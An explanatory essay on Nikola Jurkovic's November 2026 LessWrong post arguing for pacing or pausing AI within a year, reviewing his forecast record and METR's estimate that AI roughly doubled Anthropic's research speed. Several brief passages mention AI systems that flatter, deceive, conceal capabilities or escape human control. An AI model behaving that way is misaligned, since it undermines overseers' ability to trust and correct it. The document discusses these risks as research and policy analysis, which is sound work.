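# Nikola Jurkovic's essay on orienting to one-year AGI timelines

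## What the essay claims and the terms it uses

*Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines* is an essay that Nikola Jurkovic, a researcher at the AI-testing nonprofit METR, posted on the forum LessWrong on 13 November 2026. Jurkovic argues that superintelligence, AI better than the best people at nearly every intellectual task, may be less than two years away unless someone deliberately slows its development. He therefore thinks that avoiding a catastrophe may require sharply slowing or temporarily stopping development within 6 to 12 months, and that people who work on AI safety should change what they do to make that happen.

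The essay appeared on LessWrong, a forum that hosts much of the public debate about catastrophic risk from AI and lets members vote on posts. At one count it had 81 points and 8 comments, and it prompted at least one reader to act. In *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (2026), Felix Moses writes that he was surprised by Jurkovic's figure of only 15 people working full-time on AI safety legislation in California. Moses was already somewhat involved in state politics, and four days after the essay he published his own survey of Californian laws and bills to work out what he should do next.

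The essay came out in November 2026, when many forecasters were revising their dates for advanced AI, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz found when he collected reactions in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026). On 5 November METR had published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how much AI is speeding up research at the company that develops the Claude models. On 20 November, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) wrote in the newsletter Transformer that some in the AI safety community had given up hope of a policy solution. Their article was titled *Policy can still work on short timelines*. Jurkovic has not given up that hope, and two of the three things he recommends to nontechnical people are forms of lobbying.

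### The author and his employer

METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research, studies the most advanced AI agents to find out whether their developers are on track to lose control of them. It runs on donations and takes no money from AI companies, though it uses free access to their models. METR's staff page lists Jurkovic as a Member of Technical Staff who works on running evaluations, threat modelling (working out how an AI system could do serious harm) and AI forecasting. He has a Harvard degree in Artificial Intelligence and Society.

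Jurkovic was at METR when he wrote the essay. A week after it appeared, METR published a review of what current models can do, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), to which he contributed. He also co-authored METR's best-known piece of research, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), which rated AI models by the length of the tasks they complete half the time, measured by how long those tasks take a skilled person. In March 2025 he wrote an article with Jared Leibowich and Tom Davidson for the research organisation Forethought, for which they interviewed AI researchers on whether advanced AI could accelerate AI progress. The forecasting company FutureSearch tracks his predicted dates alongside those of better-known forecasters.

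Jurkovic works at METR, and his essay relies on the organisation's work from its first paragraph. He calls the Anthropic assessment "substantial evidence" that superintelligence is less than two years off, even after allowing for doubts about its reliability. METR published the assessment under its own name, without listing individual authors. Jurkovic then cites an extrapolation by Ryan Greenblatt, whom METR also lists among its technical staff, to turn the findings into a date. The assessment, the extrapolation and the essay all come from people at METR, although Jurkovic posted the essay under his own name and gives several of its judgements as personal opinion.

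### The argument

Jurkovic opens with a summary in bullet points. Set out as numbered premises leading to a recommendation, it runs as follows.

1. Without a slowdown, the median date for superintelligence is perhaps early 2028. AI will probably automate much of AI research, and greatly accelerate it, during 2027.
2. Suppose the leading company fails to solve alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend, while AI progress is accelerating sharply. In a substantial share of those cases, avoiding catastrophe requires aggressive pacing or a pause in the next 6 to 12 months.
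3. Most nontechnical people in AI safety are pursuing plans that are unlikely to pay off in the next 6 to 12 months.
4. They should therefore move to work that could produce aggressive pacing or a pause in that time, while technical people measure AI progress, document its risks and keep some effort on making AI systems safe.

Jurkovic's claim about a slowdown covers only a share of the "worlds" in which the leading company does not solve alignment in time. "Worlds" is a forecaster's word for the different ways the future could go. He leaves open that a company might solve alignment, and that some of the worlds where it fails could escape catastrophe by another route, such as a later or milder slowdown. He asserts that the remaining cases are numerous enough for people to plan around them.

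Jurkovic objects to the timing of nontechnical work. He uses the phrase "theory of change", meaning an account of the steps by which a piece of work will produce its intended result. For example, someone training future civil servants may expect the trainees to enter government, rise, and one day write better rules. That plan could be sound and still take ten years. Jurkovic says that, in his opinion, most current plans are too slow to some degree.

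Jurkovic names three alternatives for nontechnical people and "plausibly many technical people". Lab advocacy means persuading AI companies, usually called "labs" in the field, to slow down or pause without government involvement. California lobbying aims at a state law or an executive order with the same effect. He recommends federal lobbying if, within six months, there is an incident roughly ten times as severe as the one at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. People would then press Congress or the Trump administration to respond with pacing or a pause. Elsewhere, he has used the Hugging Face incident as shorthand for a real company losing days of work to defending itself against an AI agent or a swarm of them.

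Jurkovic advises technical people outside the AI companies to lay what he calls the technical foundations for a pause, which means measuring how fast AI is advancing, how far it has automated AI research, and how companies divide their computing power between uses. He also advises them to gather evidence of risk through embedded assessments, in which outsiders work inside a company with access to its staff, systems and records. They would investigate incidents, signs that models pursue unintended goals, and capabilities that models conceal. He advises technical people inside the companies to give these outsiders as much access and staff time as they need.

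Jurkovic also wants some people to keep working on alignment and control in case superintelligence arrives soon. Control here means methods that let a company safely hand work to AI agents, or tell that it cannot. He most wants this work to focus on early automated researchers, the first AIs that do AI research themselves. He also includes efforts to make companies willing to give up more for safety, such as by giving safety research more computing power or keeping a model's written-out reasoning legible so that people can check it for signs of trouble.

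### The terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do, though writers set the exact threshold differently. In an earlier essay, *Orienting to 3 year AGI timelines* (2024), Jurkovic defined it as a system able to perform 95% of the remote labour that existed in 2022. "Remote" excludes work that needs a body, such as nursing or plumbing. The fixed year keeps the threshold from shifting as old jobs disappear and people invent new ones. In an edit of 17 November 2026, Jurkovic called the new essay the sequel to the old one and compared his AGI forecasts across the two, so the definition presumably still applies.

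Jurkovic sets a higher standard for superintelligence (ASI) than for AGI. Under his definitions, an AI that did 95% of remote jobs about as well as ordinary employees now do would count as AGI. It would count as ASI only if it also outperformed the best mathematicians, engineers, strategists and other experts at their own work.

In this field, a timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach some milestone. Forecasters usually state it as a median, the date by which they think AI has a 50% chance of reaching the milestone. A median of early 2028 for superintelligence leaves a 50% chance that it comes later, and a reader can't tell from the median alone how much later it might be.

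Jurkovic's median also assumes no "slowdown interventions". *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), published three days before the essay for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, attaches much the same condition to its forecasts. The condition can change a forecast substantially. When Jurkovic previously expected AGI in 2027, a commenter asked for his median for superintelligence. He answered mid-2029, and explained the delay largely by the chance of treaties, pauses, sabotage and war. The early 2028 date assumes that nobody acts on the essay's advice, so a superintelligence that arrived in 2032 after a long pause would not show the forecast to be wrong.

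The forecast is based on the idea of recursive self-improvement (RSI). AI research consists of tasks such as proposing an experiment, writing the code, running it and interpreting the result. As AI systems take over more of these tasks, a company can build its next system sooner, and that system can take over more of the remaining tasks. This loop is called recursive self-improvement once people are less and less involved in it. Hashim and colleagues use the term for the point at which AI can autonomously train a more powerful successor. If each cycle also makes the next one quicker, AI progress accelerates sharply, and people in the field call such a period an intelligence explosion. A company can automate much of its research without reaching recursive self-improvement or an intelligence explosion.

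Alignment means making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. METR warns that humanity could lose control of AI systems that are broadly more capable than people and pursue conflicting goals. It adds that superficial attempts at alignment can produce a system that flatters or deceives. A model's good behaviour is therefore weak evidence that its developer has solved alignment. When Jurkovic writes of a company solving alignment during an intelligence explosion, he means solving it while AI systems are changing fastest.

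Jurkovic states what he means by catastrophe most plainly in an open letter to his family that he published on 26 November, quoted in *AI Researcher Warns Humanity Faces a 'Coin Toss' on Survival by 2030* (Faisal, 2026). He wrote that without a substantial deliberate slowdown, the probability that humanity "is destroyed or disempowered" before the end of 2030 is about that of a coin toss.

Pacing means deliberately limiting how fast the most capable AI systems advance, without stopping. For example, a company might cap the computing power it uses for research or wait longer between generations of models. A pause is a temporary stop to the development of more capable systems, during which a company could still sell the models it already has.

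*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July 2026 statement signed by 1,386 employees of leading AI companies, did much to popularize the word "pacing". The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools that would make pacing an option. Jurkovic asks for pacing itself, on a deadline, and lists voluntary action by the companies first. He does not quantify "aggressive" in his summary. In an undated comment on his LessWrong profile, he describes pausing and pacing together as "a hazy set of actions, all of which can be practiced", which suggests that he sees no sharp line between them.

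### How "1 year" fits with early 2028

The essay's title refers to AGI, but the date in its summary is for superintelligence. Jurkovic put his median for AGI at around the end of 2027 in a 17 November edit to *Orienting to 3 year AGI timelines*, again assuming no deliberate slowdown, and named the METR assessment as his main reason. That is a little over 13 months after he posted the new essay, or roughly one year. In an earlier edit, from February 2026, he had put his median at the end of 2029.

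| What Jurkovic dates | His wording | Counted from 13 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for pacing or a pause | next 6 to 12 months | mid-May to mid-November 2027 |
| Median for AGI, no slowdown | around the end of 2027 | about 13 months |
| Median for superintelligence, no slowdown | perhaps early 2028 | roughly 14 to 17 months |
| Outer figure for superintelligence | less than 2 years | before mid-November 2028 |

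Jurkovic's median dates for AGI and superintelligence are only a few months apart. His 2024 essay gives a reason to expect this small gap. He wrote that the exact definition of AGI matters little, because once AI automates AI research, systems will soon meet practically every definition, barring a coordinated slowdown or a catastrophe. On that view, AGI and superintelligence are stages of the same rapid progress, so a forecaster who moves the AGI date two years earlier will move the superintelligence date earlier too. The 6 to 12 months is a deadline for people to act, and even the end of that period falls some weeks before Jurkovic's median date for AGI.

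## The 2024 essay on three-year timelines and how its forecasts fared

Jurkovic posted *Orienting to 3 year AGI timelines* on 22 December 2024, when his median forecast for AGI was three years away. He took that timeline as given and asked how people should act. His answers drew on several small workshops he had led, with about 50 participants in all, though he described the result as mostly his own thinking. He had also played in several wargames and helped to run one. In these exercises, people act out how companies and governments might behave as AGI approaches.

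The essay begins with a story in which AGI arrives by the end of 2027. People still do most of the research at AI companies during 2025 and 2026, which Jurkovic called the pre-automation era, but AI agents do most of it from 2027. Company leaders then spend their time dividing millions of agents among AI research, safety, commercial products, military uses and other work. Human employees mostly answer questions when agents get stuck, and by the end of 2028 they can no longer contribute to the technical work.

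Jurkovic based his priorities on this sequence. Before automation, people should find safe ways to delegate research to AI agents, because those agents will do most of the later safety research. People should also learn to tell whether their safeguards will hold, and set up ways to pause if a company can't show that its systems are safe. After automation, the outcome depends heavily on the research plan the agents follow and on how much computing power they get for safety. Jurkovic thought that giving safety 25% of a company's computing power instead of 0.1% might make a large difference.

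He then listed four conditions for humanity's survival that nobody had yet met:

- AI companies needed a sensible plan for handing research over to AI agents, including firm commitments of computing power and better methods of control.
- They needed security good enough to stop a hostile state from stealing their models.
- Countries needed a way to get through the tensions that AGI would cause. Jurkovic put the chance of nuclear war within ten years at about 15%, mostly because of those tensions.
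- The US government, which he expected to take over or closely supervise the companies, needed to do so at the right time, with a plan ready and without driving out the safety experts.

### The predictions and the outcomes

Jurkovic's most exact predictions concern two tests of AI systems. One is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems from real software projects. He expected the best model to solve about 85% of them by the end of June 2025, and the AI Futures Project made the same prediction in *AI 2027*, its April 2025 scenario of AI rapidly automating its own development. The project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) reports that the best score in mid-2025 was 74.5%. The best score was still only 80.9% at the end of the year, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, an analysis of a survey of 421 forecasters.

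The second test, RE-Bench, is METR's set of seven open-ended machine-learning problems, such as fine-tuning the old language model GPT-2. A score of 0 means no improvement on the starting code, and 1 matches a baseline set by human experts. Jurkovic expected a score of about 1.1 by the end of June 2025, above the 70th percentile of people given eight hours. Epoch AI gives 1.13 as the best score at the end of 2025, from Google's Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven problems. So models reached that level in 2025, but perhaps up to six months later than he expected.

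He also expected AI assistants to do most two-hour tasks in real-world software engineering by the end of 2025. This forecast can be roughly checked against METR's measure of task length. Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that by April 2026 AI could complete three-hour tasks 80% of the time. That is a stricter standard than "most" two-hour tasks, so Jurkovic was either right or only a few months early, at least for the kind of task METR sets.

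Jurkovic did well at predicting how OpenAI would rate the dangers of its models. OpenAI's 2023 Preparedness Framework rated them in four areas of catastrophic risk. For 2025, Jurkovic gave an 80% chance that the rating for model autonomy would rise to medium, 73% that the rating for cybersecurity would rise to medium, and 37% that the rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks would rise to high. All three ratings rose to those levels. He later wrote that he thought every category had been "hit", but OpenAI had removed the fourth, persuasion, from its framework in April 2025.

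In early 2026, Jurkovic called his 2025 predictions "pretty calibrated". He thought he had slightly overestimated scores on SWE-bench Verified and on OSWorld, a test of simple computer use. He had also overestimated public attention to AI and scores on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. The median forecaster in the survey overestimated public attention too, expecting 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, when about 0.6% did.

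Jurkovic predicted that by the end of 2026, AI agents would competently do coding tasks that take people several days. Whether he was right depends on how reliable an agent must be to count as competent. In October, Todd thought AI was on track to complete six-hour tasks, which are shorter than a working day, 80% of the time by the end of the year. The tasks are longer at METR's usual 50% standard. Jurkovic also imagined that employees of AI companies would be "thoroughly freaked out" by then. The July statement on pacing had 1,386 signatories, which suggests that many were at least worried.

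He was most clearly wrong about politics. In his story, the US government locks down the AI companies in late 2026, with oversight "bordering on nationalization". By early December 2026, it had done nothing like this. His remaining predictions, including AGI, are for 2027 and 2028.

Jurkovic used the benchmark figures to illustrate what three-year timelines would look like. He warned in advance that getting them right would not be strong evidence for those timelines, because benchmark results and real-world effects can differ so much.

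### How his date for AGI moved

Jurkovic's median has gone from the end of 2027 to the end of 2029 and back.

| Date of statement | Median for AGI | Time away | Reason he gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 December 2024 | End of 2027 | 3 years | None; the essay's starting assumption |
| July 2025 | About mid-2029 | About 4 years | A new research result |
| 12 November 2025 | "Closer to 2030" | About 4 years | None |
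| 12 February 2026 | End of 2029 | Almost 4 years | 2025 predictions too bullish, and smaller real-world effects |
| 17 November 2026 | About the end of 2027, if nobody deliberately slows AI down | About 13 months | METR's assessment of Anthropic |

The table shows that most of the first change happened during 2025. FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Six Months Later* (2025) quotes Jurkovic as saying in July 2025 that a new result was one of the most important so far for his timelines, and a large part of why he had moved from three years to four. By November he was telling a reader that his median was closer to 2030. The edit of 12 February 2026 updated the essay to match what he already believed.

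Jurkovic gave two reasons in that edit. His numbers for 2025 had been "a bit too bullish", and the progress behind them had sped up AI research and spread AI through the economy less than he expected. The second reason matters more to his argument, which depends on AI speeding up AI research. METR's November assessment provided evidence on this point and led him to move the date back to 2027.

Jurkovic attached the condition "no deliberate slowdown" to his November median but not to his February one, so the two forecasts are not quite comparable. If the February figure allowed for treaties, pauses or war, as his earlier date for superintelligence did, part of the two-year difference comes from leaving those possibilities out in November.

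### How his advice changed

Jurkovic listed his 2024 recommendations under the heading "robustly good actions". He told people to join the few organizations that would have influence over AGI, and to become someone whom decision-makers would call with a question. He advised outside researchers to multiply the importance of a project by the probability that an AI company would use the results. He also told people to plan year by year up to AGI and to "speedrun everything", which meant skipping preparatory steps wherever possible. For example, he suggested that someone planning to spend a year at an unimportant company to earn the credentials for a better one apply to the better one immediately. His other advice was to invest with AGI in mind, avoid debt and drugs that could cost people a security clearance, and look after their health.

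In the new essay, Jurkovic complains that most nontechnical plans won't pay off within 6 to 12 months, which echoes his 2024 advice to speedrun but with a much closer deadline. He still wants people to work on controlling the first AI researchers, and still wants companies to give safety more computing power. In 2024 he called safe delegation to AI agents humanity's main priority before automation, but in the new essay's summary he asks only that "some people" work on alignment and control.

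Slowing AI down is more central to the 2026 essay, where it is the aim of all three of his recommendations for nontechnical people. In the 2024 essay, a pause was a precaution for companies that couldn't show their systems were safe. The summary of the new essay doesn't mention nationalization, which took up a large part of the 2024 essay, or the earlier personal advice about money and health.

The largest change concerns people outside the AI companies. In 2024 Jurkovic deliberately left "The AI Safety Community" off his list of important players, writing that outsiders without money, connections or standing wouldn't have much leverage. He expected outside safety researchers to become irrelevant once AI agents took over the research, because governments would keep that work secret. He now relies on outsiders for lobbying and embedded assessments. The change makes some sense given that the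 government has not taken over. If companies still make their own decisions and let evaluators in, outsiders could have influence that he didn't expect in 2024.

Jurkovic had always seen some value in advocacy. On the day he posted the 2024 essay, a reader asked how anyone could affect the outcome if AGI was so close. He replied that policy work could absorb many more people and that advocacy was only beginning. He wrote that a short timeline might make the problem harder to solve, but that each new person would contribute a larger share of the total effort because so few people were working on it.

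When Jurkovic added two years to his median, moving it to the end of 2029, he wrote that he still endorsed the robustly good actions. His advice did not change much until he started to think that only about one year was left.

### His reliability as a forecaster

Jurkovic judged himself too bullish about 2025, while Todd concluded in October 2026 that almost everyone had been too cautious about the previous 18 months. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months. Todd judged his own forecasts too cautious as well. In August 2025 he had expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, which was higher than most forecasters expected,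 but models reached 94% by September.

Both judgements can be right, because Jurkovic expected much faster progress than most of the people Todd scored. Someone who expects a result in June that comes in December is too early, but closer than someone who expected it three years later. The assessment also depends on when the forecasts are checked. Jurkovic overestimated FrontierMath scores for 2025, when the best was about 41%, but nine months later models had solved nearly all of it.

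*AI 2027* fared similarly. Jurkovic worked with Lifland and FutureSearch on that project's estimate of when AI would write code better than the best human programmers (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025, *Timelines Forecast*). The AI Futures Project found that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the scenario's pace. Todd put the pace at 70% to 90% by October 2026, which made the scenario one of the most accurate forecasts he looked at. If AI also moves at 65% of the speed Jurkovic now expects, the 13 months to his median date for AGI would become about 20, putting AGI in the summer of 2028.

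However, accurate benchmark forecasts are only weak evidence that someone's AGI date is right. Epoch AI found that survey respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 predicted the 2025 scores about as well as those who expected them later. People who expect similar scores next year can still disagree by decades about what those scores imply for AGI. Jurkovic's own errors also support this, since he predicted test results better than AI's effects on research, government and public opinion.

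Jurkovic's two edits in 2026 can count for or against him. In his favour, the evidence changed direction, and keeping the same date throughout would have meant ignoring much of it. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, wrote in August that progress that year was probably somewhat, but not much, faster than the historical rate and had involved no very large jumps. Progress then sped up. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* describes the same swing among experts generally, from scepticism about short timelines in 2025 to sudden predictions of an imminent intelligence explosion in early 2026. Jurkovic also dated his changes, usually explained them and left the old predictions up.

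Jurkovic may overreact to the latest evidence. He put the later date on his essay in February 2026. Seven weeks later Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, moved their forecasts earlier because AI agents had improved at coding faster than they expected over the previous three to five months, so much of that evidence was already accumulating when Jurkovic made his edit. He then moved his median two years earlier, mainly because of one report from his own employer. His agreement with other forecasters is limited reassurance because so many of them read the same reports and each other's posts, as Mowshowitz found again in November.

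One reversal isn't enough to decide between these readings, and a median can make a change of mind look larger than it is. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 35% chance of arriving by the end of 2027 and a 50% chance by the end of 2029. If the forecaster raises the first figure to 50% after reading a report, the median moves two years earlier, although the estimate for 2027 has risen by only 15 percentage points. A disappointing report could move the median back just as far. Jurkovic's deadline of 6 to 12 months depends on the early date, so anyone who changes jobs because of it is betting that his median won't soon return to 2029.

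## How much AI is speeding up AI research at Anthropic

Jurkovic's main evidence is a METR report on one company, covering mostly one year. METR estimated that in October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and guessed that AI was most of the reason. METR wrote that a true figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times would not be surprising.

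The estimate applies to "well-specified tasks", meaning tasks that a program or a language model can grade, such as fixing a bug so that a set of tests passes. METR warned that it might be overstating the acceleration if messy work, such as deciding which research question to spend the next month on, has not sped up as much.

### METR's access and Anthropic's redactions

Anthropic invited METR in while preparing to sell shares to the public, according to Chan and Huamani's Associated Press report, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). The work ran from 12 August to 29 October, and according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) it took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people. METR held about fifteen interviews, went through internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and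 staff use of AI, and saw forecasts for a future model.

Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, along with the date each model became available to most employees. Those dates matter because a model can help build its successor long before its public release, or without ever being released. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models.

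METR controlled its own methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could redact anything that was not already public. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying the details could help other developers go faster. METR could only list this evidence in a table, without describing it. The list included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and acknowledged that the redactions made those conclusions harder to check.

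Outsiders can therefore examine the benchmark trend but must take the rest on trust. METR needs AI companies to cooperate, and it noted that it could lose access in future if it criticised redactions. One member of the team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between safety and capabilities, a division that Jurkovic had thought very important in 2024.

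METR's staff do not seem to have been trying to find a large speedup. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Those expectations make it less likely that the hidden evidence was read wishfully, but they are not a substitute for seeing it.

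### How METR measured the speedup

No single benchmark measures several years of progress well, because early AI systems fail nearly all of it and later ones pass nearly all of it. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), designed by the research group Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into one score. It uses a statistical model to estimate each system's capability and each benchmark's difficulty. The more a system's capability exceeds a benchmark's difficulty, the closer its expected result is to perfect. Because many systems are tested on overlapping sets of benchmarks, the model can place old and new systems on one scale even if they were never tested on the same benchmark.

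METR plotted the scores of Anthropic's models over time on AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the index, and found that they rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. The LessWrong user dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, puts the recent trend at 29 points a year, which would make the earlier one about 15.

METR's 95% confidence interval for the 1.9 figure runs from 1.5 to 2.8, but it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The choice of AI models and the form of the statistical model add further uncertainty. Capability has no natural unit, so an analyst has to decide how many points a model gains by going from solving 60% of a hard benchmark to solving 70%, which depends on how the difficulty of the tasks is distributed. METR's estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under different assumptions, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. An estimate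 of 1.1 would leave hardly any acceleration to explain. Models are also approaching the maximum scores on the benchmarks in Anthropic's index, so the result increasingly depends on the few that are still hard.

METR's "around two" is therefore a judgement based on both the redacted evidence and the index. Most, but not all, of the team agreed with it.

The speedup also looks smaller across the whole field than at Anthropic. It fell to 1.4 times when METR included models from all developers. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated how good its models were, which would make some of the later rise an illusion, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. The first possibility matters for the essay because Jurkovic makes a claim about when anyone will build superintelligence, while the evidence for a doubling comes from the company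 where the doubling is largest.

Claude Mythos, a larger model that Anthropic introduced in the spring of 2026, scored well above the previous trend. Someone looking only at released models could argue that this was a one-time jump, after which progress returned to its old pace, rather than a lasting acceleration. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* considered several such explanations when Mythos was still a single data point. Anthropic had been behind on ECI and might have caught up, or it might have used an unusual amount of computing power on one model and so brought forward progress that it could not repeat.

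The unreleased models make it harder to argue that there was only a one-time jump. Mowshowitz reports that adding them raised the estimate from about 1.7, in the documentation for an earlier Claude Haiku model, to about 1.9. Dprkay thinks a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one also fits the data quite well. That would still be a marked acceleration, though smaller than METR's headline figure. Dprkay also thinks that two of the unreleased models are versions of models Anthropic did release. If so, they add less independent evidence than two separate models would.

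The comparison period matters as much as the recent one. Anthropic progressed rather slowly before late 2025, which makes its later progress look faster by comparison. Using a longer history doesn't settle the matter, because AI progress had already sped up once. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of capability and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. The first such models appeared in late 2024, inside METR's comparison period, so their arrival can't by itself explain a second acceleration a year later.

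### How much of the speedup comes from AI

Jurkovic's argument depends on AI causing Anthropic's speedup, because recursive self-improvement requires AI to speed up AI research. If Anthropic is going faster because it hired more people or found one good training method, it won't necessarily keep getting faster.

METR confidently ruled out one other explanation, that the computing power Anthropic uses for training had grown faster, but it was less sure about ruling out the rest. One Anthropic researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor. Another said that coding up a single idea used to cost a day or two, so people skipped many experiments that they now run with AI's help. METR concluded that causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began, and that by October 2026 AI accounted for perhaps 80% of it. The 80% is a subjective estimate. Anthropic's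 staff did not agree on a figure, and METR's reasons for choosing this one are redacted.

Lifland and colleagues translate the two estimates into a speedup of 1.7 times due to AI alone. A simple way to get this figure is to start from the index, which puts progress at 1.9 times the old rate. The extra progress is 0.9 of the old rate, and adding 80% of that, about 0.7, to the old rate gives 1.7. The figure shocked the forecasters who calculated it. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had put the chance of a speedup that large by November at under 4%.

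Better training methods may explain part of the remainder. Tom Davidson, who studies how AI could accelerate its own development, argues in *Updates from METR report* (2026) that some recent progress came faster because progress had become easier. His example is reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good answers. He adds that this is only a small part of the explanation if one accepts METR's view of AI's role.

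METR also reported no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, such as a shortage of data or of computing power for experiments. This is one of its most important findings for Jurkovic, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind it. Davidson concludes that if a company has roughly doubled its speed by adding research labour, that disproves the strongest claims that a lack of computing power would prevent such a speedup. He adds that the shortage could still start to limit progress at three or four times the old speed.

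METR understood that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, so in October 2026 the speedup came mainly from people working with AI. Anthropic's researchers did tell METR of "signs of life" that suggested AI might soon make such contributions without that help.

### Why doubling progress takes more than doubling productivity

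"Twice as fast" implies that Anthropic's researchers now get much more than twice as much done. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who did not work on the assessment, explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026).

AI models improve because companies train them with more computing power and because researchers find methods that get more out of the same computing power. Research labour helps only with the second. If better methods used to supply half of all progress, and computing power keeps contributing at its old pace, methods must contribute three times as much as before to double the overall rate of progress. If they used to supply two-thirds, the multiple is 2.5. Cotra estimates a multiple of 2.5 to 3, which she widens to 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the size of the speedup and AI's share of it.

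Labour is also only one of the ingredients of a better method. Researchers have to test their ideas, and tests take computing power. Cotra uses a standard formula from economics, the Cobb-Douglas function, and assumes that labour and computing power for experiments matter equally:

research progress = √(labour × computing power for experiments)

If computing power stays the same, doubling research progress takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times. The table applies her two steps to the middle and both ends of METR's range, assuming that better methods previously accounted for between half and two-thirds of progress and that the whole speedup came from extra labour.

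| Speedup of overall progress | Required speedup in finding better methods | Required increase in research labour |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.5 to 1.6 times | 2 to 3 times |
| 2 times | 2.5 to 3 times | 6 to 9 times |
| 3 times | 4 to 5 times | 16 to 25 times |

Doubling the workforce's productivity would speed up overall progress by only 20% to 30%. The table also makes METR's uncertainty look larger, because an overall speedup of 1.3 might need only the help a good coding assistant could plausibly give, while a speedup of 3 would need something close to a new kind of workforce.

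Cotra then adjusts her estimate upwards, because researchers who work faster use up the easy discoveries faster, and holding the new pace takes more and more labour. She thinks that after several months of this the current figure may be about 10 times, though she calls it very uncertain. She asks readers to imagine each researcher living through ten days for every day that passes outside, and doubts that Anthropic could have achieved the same by hiring any number of people. Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, reaches a similar figure in a statement that Häggström (2026) quotes at length in *Crunch time is now more than ever*.

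The estimate that doubling progress would take 6 to 9 times the labour assumes that labour and computing power matter equally. If labour counted for 70% of research and computing power for 30%, doubling progress would take about 4 or 5 times the labour. No reasonable weighting of the two lowers the figure to 2 times.

In informal Slack polls, where they voted with emoji, Anthropic staff said on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, which is close to Cotra's figure. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. In May, reviewing an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) had objected that the company's staff survey offered little evidence because of its small sample and its framing, and because people judge their own speedup badly. The Slack polls are the same kind of evidence, and agreeing with Cotra's model doesn't make them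 reliable.

Counts of code are less subjective, but harder to interpret. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's engineers were producing 8 times as much code in mid-2026 as in earlier years, though the company warned that this almost certainly overstated the true gain in productivity. Starting from that figure, and assuming that the new code was as good and as concise as the old, Thomas Kwa of METR found that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' effective output in every economic model he tried (Kwa 2026). He noted that others at METR disagreed.

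### Automation at Anthropic and pretraining at OpenAI

Anthropic has also published its own estimate of how far it has automated its research and development. Lifland and colleagues describe a graph that tracks the share of the company's tasks at each level of automation. Häggström calls the change over 12 months a paradigm shift. Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extended the trend to project that Claude would be leading Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027. So on this measure, people were still leading it in the autumn of 2026.

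The share of tasks that AI automates doesn't translate directly into an increase in labour. If AI did a quarter of the work and didn't help with the rest, researchers would finish only about a third faster. To make them 10 times as fast, it would have to do 90% of the work. AI could also produce a tenfold increase by greatly speeding up the work that people still lead, or by doing a lot of work that nobody would otherwise have done. Both are plausible, and the researcher who told METR about the skipped experiments described something like the second. Anthropic's graph is good evidence that automation is advancing, but it can't confirm Cotra's tenfold estimate.

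On 22 November, nine days after Jurkovic's essay, OpenAI provided evidence that helps to show whether Anthropic is a special case. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published a record of the company's pretraining loss. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. Perplexity is the same measurement on another scale. Pachocki hoped that AI companies could use the measure to agree on shared safety standards.

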